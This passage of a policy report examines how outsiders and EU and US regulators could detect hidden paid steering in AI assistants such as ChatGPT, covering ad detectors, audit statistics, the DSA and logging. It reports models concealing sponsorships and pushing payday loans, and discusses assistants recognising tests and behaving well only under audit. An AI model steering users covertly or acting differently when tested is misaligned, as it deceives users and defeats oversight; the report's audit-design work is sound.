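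Ads were rare. 226 servers returned one, and 579 (0.57%) either returned ads or declared them in their descriptions. Among 122,656 packages that people install on their own computers, 52 contained ads. These counts are lower limits, because the team could not see behind logins and did not reach every tool. They also don't measure how much each server is used, and one popular hotel server with ads could affect more people than many rarely used servers.

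The operators of about half of the 226 servers had inserted ads themselves, although 173 advertising networks now sell to AI agents or the apps around them. Most of the operators' ads were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission when somebody buys. The site wem3.ai, for example, sends links from the affiliate network Awin through its own web address. The server might have listed the same product without a commission, so an affiliate link is evidence of a commercial interest but not, by itself, of steering.

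The servers adjusted their ads to the question. Pouryousef and colleagues measured the overlap between two responses as the number of ads they shared divided by the number of distinct ads across both. If each response has three ads and they share two, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. When the team repeated a question, the average overlap was 0.94. It fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic and by 0.40 when they kept the topic but changed the purpose, for example by asking to buy the product online. For 45% of the tools, however, the topic made no difference to the ads.

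The disclosures did not adapt, and there weren't many of them:

| Information given with the ad | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| A label such as "sponsored" | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| The reason for choosing this ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the links also hid their destinations. Ordinary ad-blocking lists would help little, because EasyList, the main one, recognised only 4.5% of the links.

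Even a proper label may not reach the user, because the model reads it as ordinary text and can leave it out. Pouryousef and colleagues examined only the server's response, so they don't know how often this happens. The models in the flight tests usually failed to disclose a sponsorship, so such omissions may be common. The team proposes attaching to each paid item a standard set of fields that the app would display whatever the model wrote.

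OpenAI could keep its promise about its own ads while ChatGPT passed on an affiliate recommendation from a third-party tool. But such tools are one of the few routes for commercial influence that an outsider can inspect directly. A researcher can call a hotel tool without the assistant, see the paid entry, and then give a model the list with and without that entry.

### Software that looks for ads in the text

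Another approach is to look for passages in the answers that sound like advertising. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested programs that do this automatically. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, is answering with the help of retrieved text.) They started with 30,731 answers from Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat. A language model had inserted ads into copies of 13,996 of these.

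They trained several detectors on part of this collection, then acted as an advertiser trying to evade them. Four new prompts produced ads that were either overt or covert and appealed to either reason or emotion. An overt ad praises the product openly, while a covert one mentions it in passing, perhaps as one option among several. A rational appeal gives details such as the price or battery life, and an emotional one describes, for example, how good a holiday will feel.

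| Detector | Ads in the original style | Overt and emotional | Covert and rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word or word piece | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each word or word piece | 98.3% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, counting words | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |

The table gives the share of ads each detector found. Newer language models wrote the ads in the last two columns, so part of the decline comes from the change in the model writing the ads. Covert ads were harder to find than overt ones in all 28 comparisons of ads written by the same model, and significantly harder in 26. The random forest, which is light enough to run as an ad blocker on a phone, missed more than half of the covert, rational ads.

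ModernBERT performed very well on a test in which about 31% of the answers contained an ad, but the share might be far smaller in real use. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean answers. If 100 of every 100,000 answers from an assistant contained a hidden ad, the detector would find 99 or 100 of them and also flag about 220 clean answers, so about two out of three alarms would be false. An auditor could still use it to choose which answers to read, but shouldn't treat each alarm as a proven ad.

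The test may also have been easier than a real case. The prompts had the model insert a promotion and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, so each ad was a passage by one writer inside a text by another, and a detector could learn to spot the change of writer. An assistant that steered its users would probably write the whole answer with one model. Heineking and colleagues expect difficulty detecting promotions made by methods that alter the probability of each word (AdSteer is one), because the promotion may then be spread through the answer, with no single sentence to find.

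These detectors cannot catch framing or omission. If payment shifts an answer about Santa Fe towards desert retreats, there may be no promotional sentence to detect. If the operator removes a cheaper hotel from the search results, the evidence is the hotel's absence, and the finished answer contains nothing unusual.

The training data is a further difficulty. The detectors' examples of clean answers came from real commercial systems, and nobody outside those companies could certify that the answers were free of commercial influence. If one of the systems had been favouring a partner, the detectors would have learned to treat that favouritism as clean.

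### How many answers a comparison needs

An auditor can count how often a product appears in two groups of answers instead of judging each answer. The number of answers needed depends mostly on how much the two rates differ.

Suppose the cottages appear in 20% of answers without steering, and the auditor wants to know whether steering has raised this to 22%. Two choices come first. A significance level of 5% means that if there is no real difference, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the difference is real, the test will find it 80% of the time. For two mention rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

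n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 20% and 22%, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1716 = 0.3316, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The result is about 6,500 answers per group. If steering had doubled the rate to 40%, about 80 answers per group would be enough.

| Mention rate with steering (20% without) | Answers needed per group |
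|---|---|
| 21% | 25,600 |
| 22% | 6,500 |
| 25% | 1,100 |
| 30% | 290 |
| 40% | 80 |

Halving the difference an audit is trying to detect between two groups of answers roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A small study can therefore catch blatant steering but provides little evidence about subtle steering. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 351 answers from ChatGPT's public interface. They weren't looking for steering, but a comparison of two groups of 351 answers each could reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 29% and would usually miss a much smaller rise.

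Checking many products at once makes the test harder. An auditor who tests 100 hotels at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the assistant is honest. Lowering the level for each hotel to 0.05% would bring the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but the auditor would then need about 15,500 answers per group to tell 20% from 22%.

The formula also treats each answer as an independent draw. Asking one question 6,500 times would satisfy this fairly well, but the result would apply only to that question. A better design uses many questions, with the same ones in both groups, so that differences between the questions cancel out.

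None of this is prohibitively expensive. SE Ranking collected 50,006 answers on one date, enough for several of the comparisons in the table. If sample size were the only obstacle, someone could probably have settled the question by now.

### The missing comparison group

The formula needs two groups of answers, one with steering and one without. An outsider has only the answers that ChatGPT gives, and doesn't know which group they belong to. Suppose an auditor asks for hotels in Santa Fe a million times and finds the cottages in 22.0% of the answers, give or take a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the rate without steering would have been 20% or 22%. Collecting more answers would make the 22.0% more precise but wouldn't help the auditor estimate the rate without steering.

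Outsiders have looked for substitutes, such as the period before ads existed. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, took this approach in *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*. The agency noticed odd patterns in how often its clients' brands appeared in ChatGPT, traced them back to 1 December 2025, and called this a "smoking gun" because OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026.

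Brand visibility in ChatGPT may well have shifted, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's plans to sell ads were the cause. OpenAI could have updated the model or changed how it searches the web. December is also peak shopping season, when shops and reviewers rewrite many pages. Any of these would change brand visibility whether or not OpenAI was about to sell ads. To isolate the effect of advertising, Seer Interactive would have needed to compare ChatGPT with a version that went through the same updates but had no advertising business behind it.

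Comparing countries is a better substitute, because ads launched at different times in different places. They began in the United States in February, and OpenAI launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea on 11 August. A researcher could have asked the same questions from Britain and from a country without ads, before and after that date. Suppose the cottages appeared in 20% of answers in both countries before the launch, then in 26% in Britain and 25% in the other country. The shared five-point rise would probably come from a model update, leaving one point that might be related to ads.

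This design needs more answers because it compares four groups instead of two. Detecting an effect of two points would take about 13,000 answers in each group, or some 51,000 in all, about as many as SE Ranking collected. The design also misses any steering that works the same way everywhere. If OpenAI favoured an advertiser in training or in a search index that all countries share, the rate would rise equally in both places and the difference would be zero. Ads now run in 89 countries, which leaves fewer places to compare.

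Advertisers have an advantage over other outsiders because they can switch their own payments on and off. SE Ranking bought ads in ChatGPT for about two weeks and received more than 97,000 views and 1,263 clicks. An advertiser could choose at random which weeks to advertise and count how often ChatGPT recommended it each week. Over a long enough period, model updates would fall about equally on weeks with and without ads. SE Ranking does not describe such a test, but a consumer group with a modest budget could usefully run one with a willing business.

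If a company appeared more often in its advertising weeks, that would be strong evidence against answer independence. Finding no difference would show that ordinary customers don't get better treatment in answers when they buy ads, but it wouldn't rule out a private deal or self-preferencing. The comparison would also be less clear if the effects of advertising continued into weeks without ads, for example if a week of advertising led bloggers to write about the company and ChatGPT then drew on their posts.

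The operator doesn't need any of these substitutes, since it can remove the commercial inputs and run the same questions again.

### Personal answers and changing systems

Outside testers also may not see what ordinary users see. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists limited visibility, unrepresentative samples and biased inference among the usual problems of audits conducted without a platform's cooperation.

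Many researchers send their questions through the company's API for software developers, because it is quicker and lets them choose the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked whether this gives the same results as the public website. They sent each question to ChatGPT's website and then, typically 0.17 seconds after receiving the answer, to OpenAI's API. On average, the two answers shared only 12.0% of their displayed source websites. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. Some of the difference must be ordinary variation, since answers change when a question is repeated, but the API and the website also displayed different kinds of sources. Finding no commercial influence through the API would therefore be weak evidence that the product people use is free of it.

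For each test on the website, the team used a fresh browser profile without logging in, so that no earlier conversation could affect the answer. This is good experimental practice, but many users have months of past chats that ChatGPT may draw on. Tests with a blank profile would miss any steering aimed only at people the assistant had classified as wealthy, recently engaged, or loyal to a particular airline.

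Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can also target specific ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or the unique identifier of a phone. A hotel chain, for example, might upload a list of its former guests. Test accounts with newly created email addresses won't be on these lists, so they will miss such campaigns, and a study of them will understate how closely ads are targeted at individuals. Researchers could give some accounts a history by signing up for newsletters and booking a few rooms, but doing this for thousands of accounts would be slow and expensive.

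The product also changes while people are studying it. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August. According to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026), the company confirmed in October that it was testing a format that appears while ChatGPT is processing a request. By then, SE Ranking's finding that every ad appeared below the answer was about three months old. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) gives a much higher ad rate for video gaming chats in September than either earlier study found overall.

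Outsiders may not know which model they have tested. ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out users which model they are using. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the chatbot, it answered GPT-5.6 Luna, but they couldn't verify this. If the cottages appeared more often in October than in September, a tester couldn't rule out that a different model had written the answers. Running a fixed set of questions every day would at least show when the answers changed, and an auditor could then ask the operator what happened that day.

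### Systems that recognise a test

An assistant could also behave well only while someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. There is no public evidence that any assistant hides commercial steering from testers, but outside testers would have trouble noticing if one did.

An operator could recognise testers by their behaviour. A tester might ask for a hotel in Santa Fe 6,500 times, open a new browser profile for each question, and never reply to the answer, which few real customers would do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made their test look more natural by sending requests through home internet connections in the Netherlands and using questions that real people had written, with the original spelling. But the questions came from two public collections of chats, so a determined company could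 look them up.

A language model might also detect from a prompt's wording that it is being tested and answer more cautiously, even if nobody at the company arranged this. A formal, complete question ("Please recommend one hotel and disclose any commercial relationship") is more likely to have this effect than a hurried one. So asking directly about sponsorship may change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure.

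Researchers who study other kinds of misbehaviour have tried to make their tests harder to tell from real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which examines agents that do more than they should, uses a second model to play the user. This model receives an existing conversation and is instructed to continue it as the same person, consistent with the earlier messages. In one version it only observes, so researchers can see what the agent does without outside pressure. An auditor could test a shopping assistant in the same way, starting from a real conversation about a trip, donated with the traveller's consent, and having the simulated traveller ask about hotels several messages later.

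Realistic conversations are harder to compare because they soon go in different directions. A practical audit would probably use thousands of short, identical questions to measure small differences, and a few hundred long conversations to check whether the assistant behaves the same way there. If the cottages appeared in 20% of the short answers and 35% of the long ones, the auditor would have reason to investigate, though the difference might simply be due to travellers mentioning that they wanted peace and quiet.

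## How EU law applies to ChatGPT and what it leaves out

EU law already bans most hidden paid recommendations and will soon require OpenAI to publish its labelled ads. But no rule plainly requires OpenAI to test whether ChatGPT's answers contain hidden paid recommendations. Only OpenAI can rerun those answers without advertisers' payments, though the European Commission now has powers to investigate how ChatGPT works.

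### The designation of 31 August 2026

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. The other two services in the category, Google Search and Bing, declare 364 million and 119 million. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, points out that companies count their own users and that the Commission publishes the figures without endorsing the method. OpenAI has since reported 185.6 million users for the six months to the end of September in its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

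The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and counts it as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a prompt (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a search engine must let people search more or less the whole web and may give results "in any format", so a written answer can qualify as well as a list of links. OpenAI did not contest the label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

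Two similar assistants could fall under different advertising rules if one is built into a social network and the other is not. Before the designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to a website, but that the conclusion would have been different for an assistant inside a social network, such as Grok.

OpenAI has four months from the Commission's notification to comply, so its deadline falls around the turn of the year. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will help the Commission supervise the company. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

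OpenAI does not appear to have published an ad repository yet. On 30 October, its DSA page offered contact points, a form for reporting illegal content, links to transparency reports and the user figure, but no repository, risk assessment or audit. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, covers who may advertise and where ads may appear, but doesn't mention a repository. The deadline has not passed. The audit will take much longer. The first very large services came under the DSA's strictest duties in August 2023 and published their audit reports about 15 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first report would appear in the spring of 2028.

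### Duties for search engines and duties for platforms

Some of the DSA's advertising rules do not apply to ChatGPT because it is a search engine. In the Council of the European Union's text, Articles 26 and 27 apply to "providers of online platforms", which host and publish content their users supply.

| Article | Duty | Written for | Does it bind ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Label each ad, name the advertiser and payer, avoid profiling by sensitive data | Online platforms | Not as a search engine |
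| 27 | Explain the main parameters of recommender systems | Online platforms | Not as a search engine |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| 38 | Offer a recommender option without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, though nobody knows what the option would look like |
| 39 | Keep an ad repository | Very large platforms and search engines that show ads | Yes |
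| 40 | Give data to regulators and vetted researchers | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |

Burges Salmon lists recommender transparency among ChatGPT's new duties. This may refer to Article 38, since Article 27, as worded, does not cover search engines. ChatGPT may therefore have no DSA duties on ad labels or ranking parameters for its auditor to examine.

Another consequence, noted in TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*, is that Article 26's ban on ads based on profiling with sensitive data may not protect ChatGPT's users, who often tell it things they would keep out of a search box. EU data protection law, which the DSA leaves intact, still restricts the use of such data. OpenAI's own policies also reduce the risk. It says it does not place ads in conversations about a user's own sensitive health condition, and its help page states that personalised ads are not initially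 available in the European Economic Area. But OpenAI can change these policies whenever it likes. In April, for example, it stopped automatically excluding ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice.

Part of ChatGPT might also count as an online platform, because users can publish custom chatbots for others to use. Articles 26 and 27 would then apply to that part. OpenAI could argue that this part is exempt, because the DSA exempts a hosting feature that is minor and purely ancillary to another service.

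The DSA's definitions of "advertisement" and "recommender system" mention only online platforms. Under a literal reading, a search engine could never show an advertisement or use a recommender system, and the references to search engines in Articles 38 and 39 would have no effect. A court would probably reject that reading, and Google and Microsoft evidently don't rely on it, since Google Search and Bing already have ad repositories.

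### Applying the search-engine duties to a conversation

Article 38 is harder to apply to ChatGPT than to a feed. When ChatGPT searches the web, an algorithm selects which pages to fetch and cite, but the user receives one written answer, so it is hard to tell what the system ranked first. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations should count as profiling, and that letting users turn memory off and open a "temporary chat" might be enough to comply.

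Even in a temporary chat, a user who mentions her job, her insomnia and her home town in the first few messages will get answers that take them into account. It is unclear whether this is profiling or just following the conversation, and an assistant that ignored everything except the latest message would be close to useless. Temporary chats are the closest ChatGPT setting to one without profiling, and OpenAI shows no ads in them.

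The repository duty is clearer, but how it applies to targeting is open to dispute. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their products may be relevant. Article 39, reproduced in Prighter's *Additional online advertising transparency*, requires each entry to give the main parameters used to present an ad to "particular groups of recipients". Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish each advertiser's hints, because they would show whether a company can ask for its ads to appear when someone describes symptoms or a failing relationship. She expects OpenAI to object that the rule covers only ads aimed at groups of people.

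This objection is plausible for a hint such as "weekend trips" but weaker for "people who can't sleep", which describes a group in any ordinary sense. Other kinds of targeting are easier to classify. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that advertisers could already target places and custom audiences, both of which select people. The Commission could settle the matter in the repository guidelines that X complained were never issued.

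### Chat without a web search

ChatGPT often answers from what the model learned in training, without searching the web. Those conversations may fall outside the designation, and they could be a large share of the total. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the 159.1 million users OpenAI counts for "ChatGPT search" as only a slice of ChatGPT's users in the EU.

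On a narrow reading, the strict duties cover only ChatGPT's search function. Snapchat is a precedent, since the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging. On a broad reading, the designation covers all of ChatGPT as a single product. The decision does not appear to separate the functions, and users no longer choose between them because ChatGPT starts searches automatically.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a position between the two. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and chat without search could be one of those systems. The Commission also referred to related systems when it described its new investigative powers. Treating chat without search as a related system would bring it into the risk assessment, but not necessarily under every other duty.

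Suppose a user in Berlin asks ChatGPT for a quiet place to stay near Santa Fe. ChatGPT searches the web and suggests four hotels. She then asks which is best for a light sleeper, and it answers without searching again. An ad for the Pueblo & Pine cottages appears below the second answer. On the narrowest reading of the law, OpenAI could leave that ad out of its repository, but would have to list it if it had appeared below the first answer.

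The wording of Article 39 favours applying it to all ads in ChatGPT, not only those shown with search results. It covers ads that the provider of a search engine presents on its "online interfaces", which the DSA defines as any software, including a website or an app. ChatGPT's app is one piece of software. The definition also includes "a part" of a website, so OpenAI could argue that only the part with search results counts. But it would then need to sort its ads by whether the model had searched, and publishing all of them would probably be less work.

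The broad reading, which treats the chat as a search engine, would help with ads and risk assessments. But if someone had trained the model to prefer one hotel chain, this reading would not make that preference an advertisement.

### Four cases under the definition of an advertisement

Under Article 3 of the DSA, an advertisement is information "designed to promote the message of a legal or natural person" that a service presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". The definition covers both commercial and non-commercial purposes and doesn't specify a format, such as a box or a label.

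| Case | Is it an advertisement under the DSA? | Would it appear in a repository? |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsored unit below the answer | Yes | Yes |
| A paid mention inside the answer | Probably | It should, if OpenAI reports it |
| A recommendation that earns a commission | Usually not, unless the commission buys promotion | Usually not |
| OpenAI favouring its own product | No | No |

The sponsored unit is simple. The owner of the cottages pays OpenAI to show a box, and the box promotes the cottages.

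A paid sentence inside the answer should count as an advertisement too. If the owner pays OpenAI to have ChatGPT recommend the cottages, OpenAI receives money specifically for promoting them, and leaving the payment out of the repository would breach Article 39. OpenAI could argue that the sentence was not the owner's message because ChatGPT wrote it. That argument seems weak when the owner has bought the recommendation, but it is stronger when the owner has only paid to move the cottages' website up the list of sources, because the model may read the page and still recommend somewhere else.

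An honest entry for a paid mention would also be awkward to write, because the repository must include the content of each ad and ChatGPT might phrase the recommendation differently for every user. OpenAI could list the advertiser, the payment's purpose and a sample of the answers. More importantly, a company willing to hide a payment from its users is unlikely to enter it in a public archive. Article 39 therefore does little to help regulators find hidden payments, though it gives them a reason to punish the ones they find.

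Whether a commission makes a recommendation an advertisement depends on what the money buys. If every hotel pays OpenAI the same 2% on each booking, none has paid specifically for promotion. But if the cottages offer 5% in return for more frequent recommendations, the extra $12 on a $400 stay looks like payment for promotion, and the recommendation would probably be an advertisement.

A third-party tool may earn the commission instead, as with the affiliate links that researchers found in tools for AI agents. OpenAI then receives nothing, so its repository would probably have no entry. The rule that repositories must include users' declared commercial posts does not require one either, because it covers only posts on very large online platforms.

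OpenAI's own products fall outside the definition because nobody pays OpenAI to promote them. If ChatGPT recommended OpenAI's coding tool over a better rival, the repository would not record it. The repository would also omit any ad that OpenAI had refused to run. Since September, OpenAI's ad policies have stated that it may decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. Publishers commonly reserve such rights, and there is no evidence that OpenAI has both refused a rival's ads and disfavored that rival in ChatGPT's answers. But if a rival were excluded from both, the repository would not show it.

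### Other EU rules on hidden advertising

Older EU laws fill several of these gaps, and the DSA leaves them in force. Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, online services must make commercial communications clearly identifiable and identify whom they are made for. This rule covers search engines as well as platforms, so ChatGPT must label its ads even though Article 26 of the DSA doesn't apply to it.

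The most direct rule on paid answers is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading consumers. Since 2022, its list of practices that are always illegal has included search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertising or payment for a higher ranking. A regulator doesn't have to prove that a particular consumer made a bad choice. The ban also covers indirect payment, and the law that introduced it gives a higher commission as one example. The ban would apply to the cottages' 5% deal, but not to the standard 2% fee that every hotel pays.

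It is uncertain whether a single paragraph from ChatGPT counts as "search results". The designation makes it easier to argue that it does, since the Commission has accepted that a conversational service can be a search engine. But the directive is a separate law, and a consumer court would not have to follow the Commission's view. If the ban did not apply, a regulator could still use the directive's general rules against misleading omissions and hidden commercial intent, but would have to show that the omission was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

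The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 comes closest to covering OpenAI's own products. It protects businesses that depend on online services to reach customers. Search engines must publicly describe the main parameters of their rankings and their relative importance, which partly makes up for the missing Article 27. If businesses can pay to influence the ranking, the search engine must explain how. It must also describe any differences in how it treats its own products or those of companies it controls. The regulation defines a search engine in almost the same way as the DSA, so OpenAI would have difficulty claiming to be one only under the DSA.

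In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation that imposes these duties as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. The Commission considered most of the regulation redundant after the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. But for a search engine that shows ads in conversation, repeal would remove a duty to explain paid ranking that Article 27 of the DSA does not replace. The duties remain until a repeal takes effect.

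The Digital Markets Act goes further than disclosure by prohibiting the largest digital companies, called "gatekeepers", from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. OpenAI is not a gatekeeper. Vermeulen and Lemoine think designating ChatGPT under this law "no longer looks far-fetched" because the law regulates search engines, though OpenAI would have to meet separate thresholds.

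The AI Act is less useful against ordinary commercial steering. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recommending a slightly worse hotel is unlikely to meet that threshold. The Act also bans exploiting people's economic or social situation in a harmful way, which might cover an assistant that pushed payday loans on someone who needed money for insulin, as most models in the sponsorship tests did. It also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure does not reveal who paid for the system's advice.

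In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026. Its preparatory consultation covered manipulative design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation, all of which overlap with what a commercial assistant could do. But Parliament and national governments have to agree on any proposal before it becomes law, and companies usually get time to adapt, so the act cannot address the ads ChatGPT is showing now.

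### US law on disguised advertising

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA's repository or annual audit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Under its 2015 policy on disguised ads, an ad is deceptive if reasonable consumers would mistake it for something else, such as independent advice. An unlabelled paid recommendation in an assistant's answer fits this description well.

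FTC staff applied the same idea to search in 2013, when they sent letters asking search companies to separate paid results clearly from unpaid ones. The staff also advised that if a voice service is paid to recommend a restaurant, it should disclose the payment aloud. In 2023, FTC staff wrote that users should know when an AI product steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. These documents show how the staff read the law, but they do not bind a court.

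Under the FTC's endorsement guides, people who recommend a product should also disclose any financial connection, such as an affiliate commission, that would affect how much weight the audience gives the recommendation. It is less certain how the guides apply when a company's own software makes the recommendation, though a commission would be just as relevant to the user.

OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers gives American regulators another basis for action. If they did, the promise would be a false claim about the product, whether or not any single answer counted as an ad. The FTC can demand internal documents, but only after it decides to investigate, and the general ban on deception does not require OpenAI to keep the records that would show whether the promise was true.

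### Enforcing old rules or adding a new one

There is a good case for enforcing existing law before writing more. A secret payment for a recommendation would probably breach both the DSA and EU consumer law, and US law as well if American users saw the answer. Burges Salmon notes that the Commission looks at what a service does, not what it is called, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by using a new format. The problem with X's repository was also one of compliance, since Article 39 already required the missing entries.

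Vermeulen and Lemoine point to the DSA's risk assessment rules, which could reach beyond labelled ads. OpenAI will have to account for its advertising system in its annual risk assessment. Article 34 also covers how an algorithm selects and promotes information, which is close to how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. The systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, and the DSA counts consumer protection among these rights. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI, without new legislation, to assess whether commercial interests affect ChatGPT's answers.

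This approach would depend on the Commission insisting on a test for commercial influence, because the DSA doesn't specify one. Auditors of the large platforms judged risk assessments mainly by their paperwork, so OpenAI could respond with a short written explanation that its ads run on separate systems. The DSA also doesn't define how large an effect would matter or require a company to keep what it would need to repeat a test later.

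Supporters of a new duty can also point to cases that existing law handles badly. Most of the rules depend on a payment. If OpenAI favoured its own products, it would have to explain this under the platform-to-business regulation, which may be repealed, and the favouring itself would be banned only if OpenAI became a gatekeeper. A uniform commission creates an incentive to steer users but is not an advertisement in the DSA's sense.

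The repository and audit duties also leave a gap for smaller assistants. They cover only designated services, so an assistant with fewer than 45 million EU users is exempt from both. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, for example, reports about 0.6 million monthly EU users for its chatbot Duck.ai. Consumer law still applies to small assistants, but regulators enforcing it would have to find hidden payments without an ad repository or audit report. A full audit of a service as small as Duck.ai would probably cost more than it was worth, so a new rule covering all assistants would have to be much less demanding.

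A voluntary code is a possible compromise. In a policy brief on codes of conduct for online advertising, the European think tank interface recommends that a code set a small number of clear transparency goals and ideally acknowledge that future legislation is needed. A code could commit OpenAI to audited tests of its answers, but only if OpenAI signed it, and a company with something to hide could decline.

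On paper, existing law is adequate for direct payments, and the Commission could remove much of the remaining doubt by issuing guidelines on context hints and on ads shown without a web search. The case for a new duty on evidence is stronger, because a ban on hidden payments does little when only the company can see them. Adding search engines to Articles 26 and 27 would take a few words and end the odd difference in how the law treats ChatGPT and an assistant inside a social network. A rule about a company's own products would need more care, because an assistant's recommendation of its maker's software may be biased or correct.

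## Which records and tests would reveal steering

A duty to preserve evidence would have to specify which records to keep. Suppose a regulator asks in December whether a hotel's payment affected an answer that ChatGPT gave in March. OpenAI can reply usefully only if it still has records of which model produced the answer, what information the model had been given, and who was paying OpenAI for what.

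A regulator can't tell from a model's answers alone whether an operator steered them, however many it collects. Suppose a model would name the cottages in Santa Fe 20% of the time, and the operator adjusts the model's word scores, as AdSteer does. Adding ln(0.4/0.2), about 0.69, to the cottages' score and ln(0.6/0.8), about −0.29, to every other score raises the 20% to exactly 40%. Another model might name the cottages 40% of the time because of its training, without any adjustment, and nobody could tell the two systems apart by their answers. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that an operator can reach any set of probabilities this way, as long as the set doesn't require a word the model would never use. The adjustment also leaves no trace in the system prompt.

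### What to record for each answer

Researchers have proposed most of the technical parts of a log. *LAAF* (2026) describes records that store the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and configuration for every output, but notes that no standard format exists. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) proposes logging each retrieval and ranking step, with a stable identifier and a score or rank for every document. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also proposes logging the tools' configuration and the decoding settings, which control how the system picks each word from the model's probabilities.

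These proposals are about accountability in general. The commercial fields in the table are inferences from the ways money can reach an answer.

| Field | What it could reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and decoding settings | A different model, or altered word probabilities | *LAAF*; Ojewale and colleagues |
| System prompt version and saved memories | A hidden line favouring a sponsor | *LAAF* for the prompt; inference for memories |
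| Retrieved items and their ranks | A source that moved up the list | *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* |
| Ranks before any commercial adjustment | How far payment moved it | Inference |
| Bids, commissions and partner status available to any step | Whether money could have affected the answer at all | Inference |
| Tools called, and tools passed over | A booking service that never had a chance | Ojewale and colleagues for tool settings; inference for the rest |
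| Ads shown, and when the system chose them | Whether the ad came before the answer | Inference |

A log entry might record that a website for cottages ranked ninth for relevance and second after the system added a bid. An auditor who had only the final rank would see a popular website in second place and could not tell that the bid had raised it.

The log has to include everything the assistant retrieved, because the assistant cites only a small part of it. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put their shopping questions to OpenAI's API, web search returned about 37 pages per answer on average, and the answer cited about three. Retrieval also seems to strongly affect which brands appear. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same prompt and found that when a run retrieved a brand's own website, the odds of that brand appearing were about 15 times higher for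 GPT and 30 times higher for Gemini. This is only a correlation, since other things may have changed between runs, but it suggests that an operator could steer answers most easily by changing what the assistant retrieves.

Even a full list of documents doesn't show which ones affected the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) argues that an audit trail should identify the documents the output was sensitive to, as well as those it cites. An auditor could estimate this by removing one document at a time and rerunning the prompt, but with 37 pages per answer, this would be practical only on a sample.

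### What to record about the service

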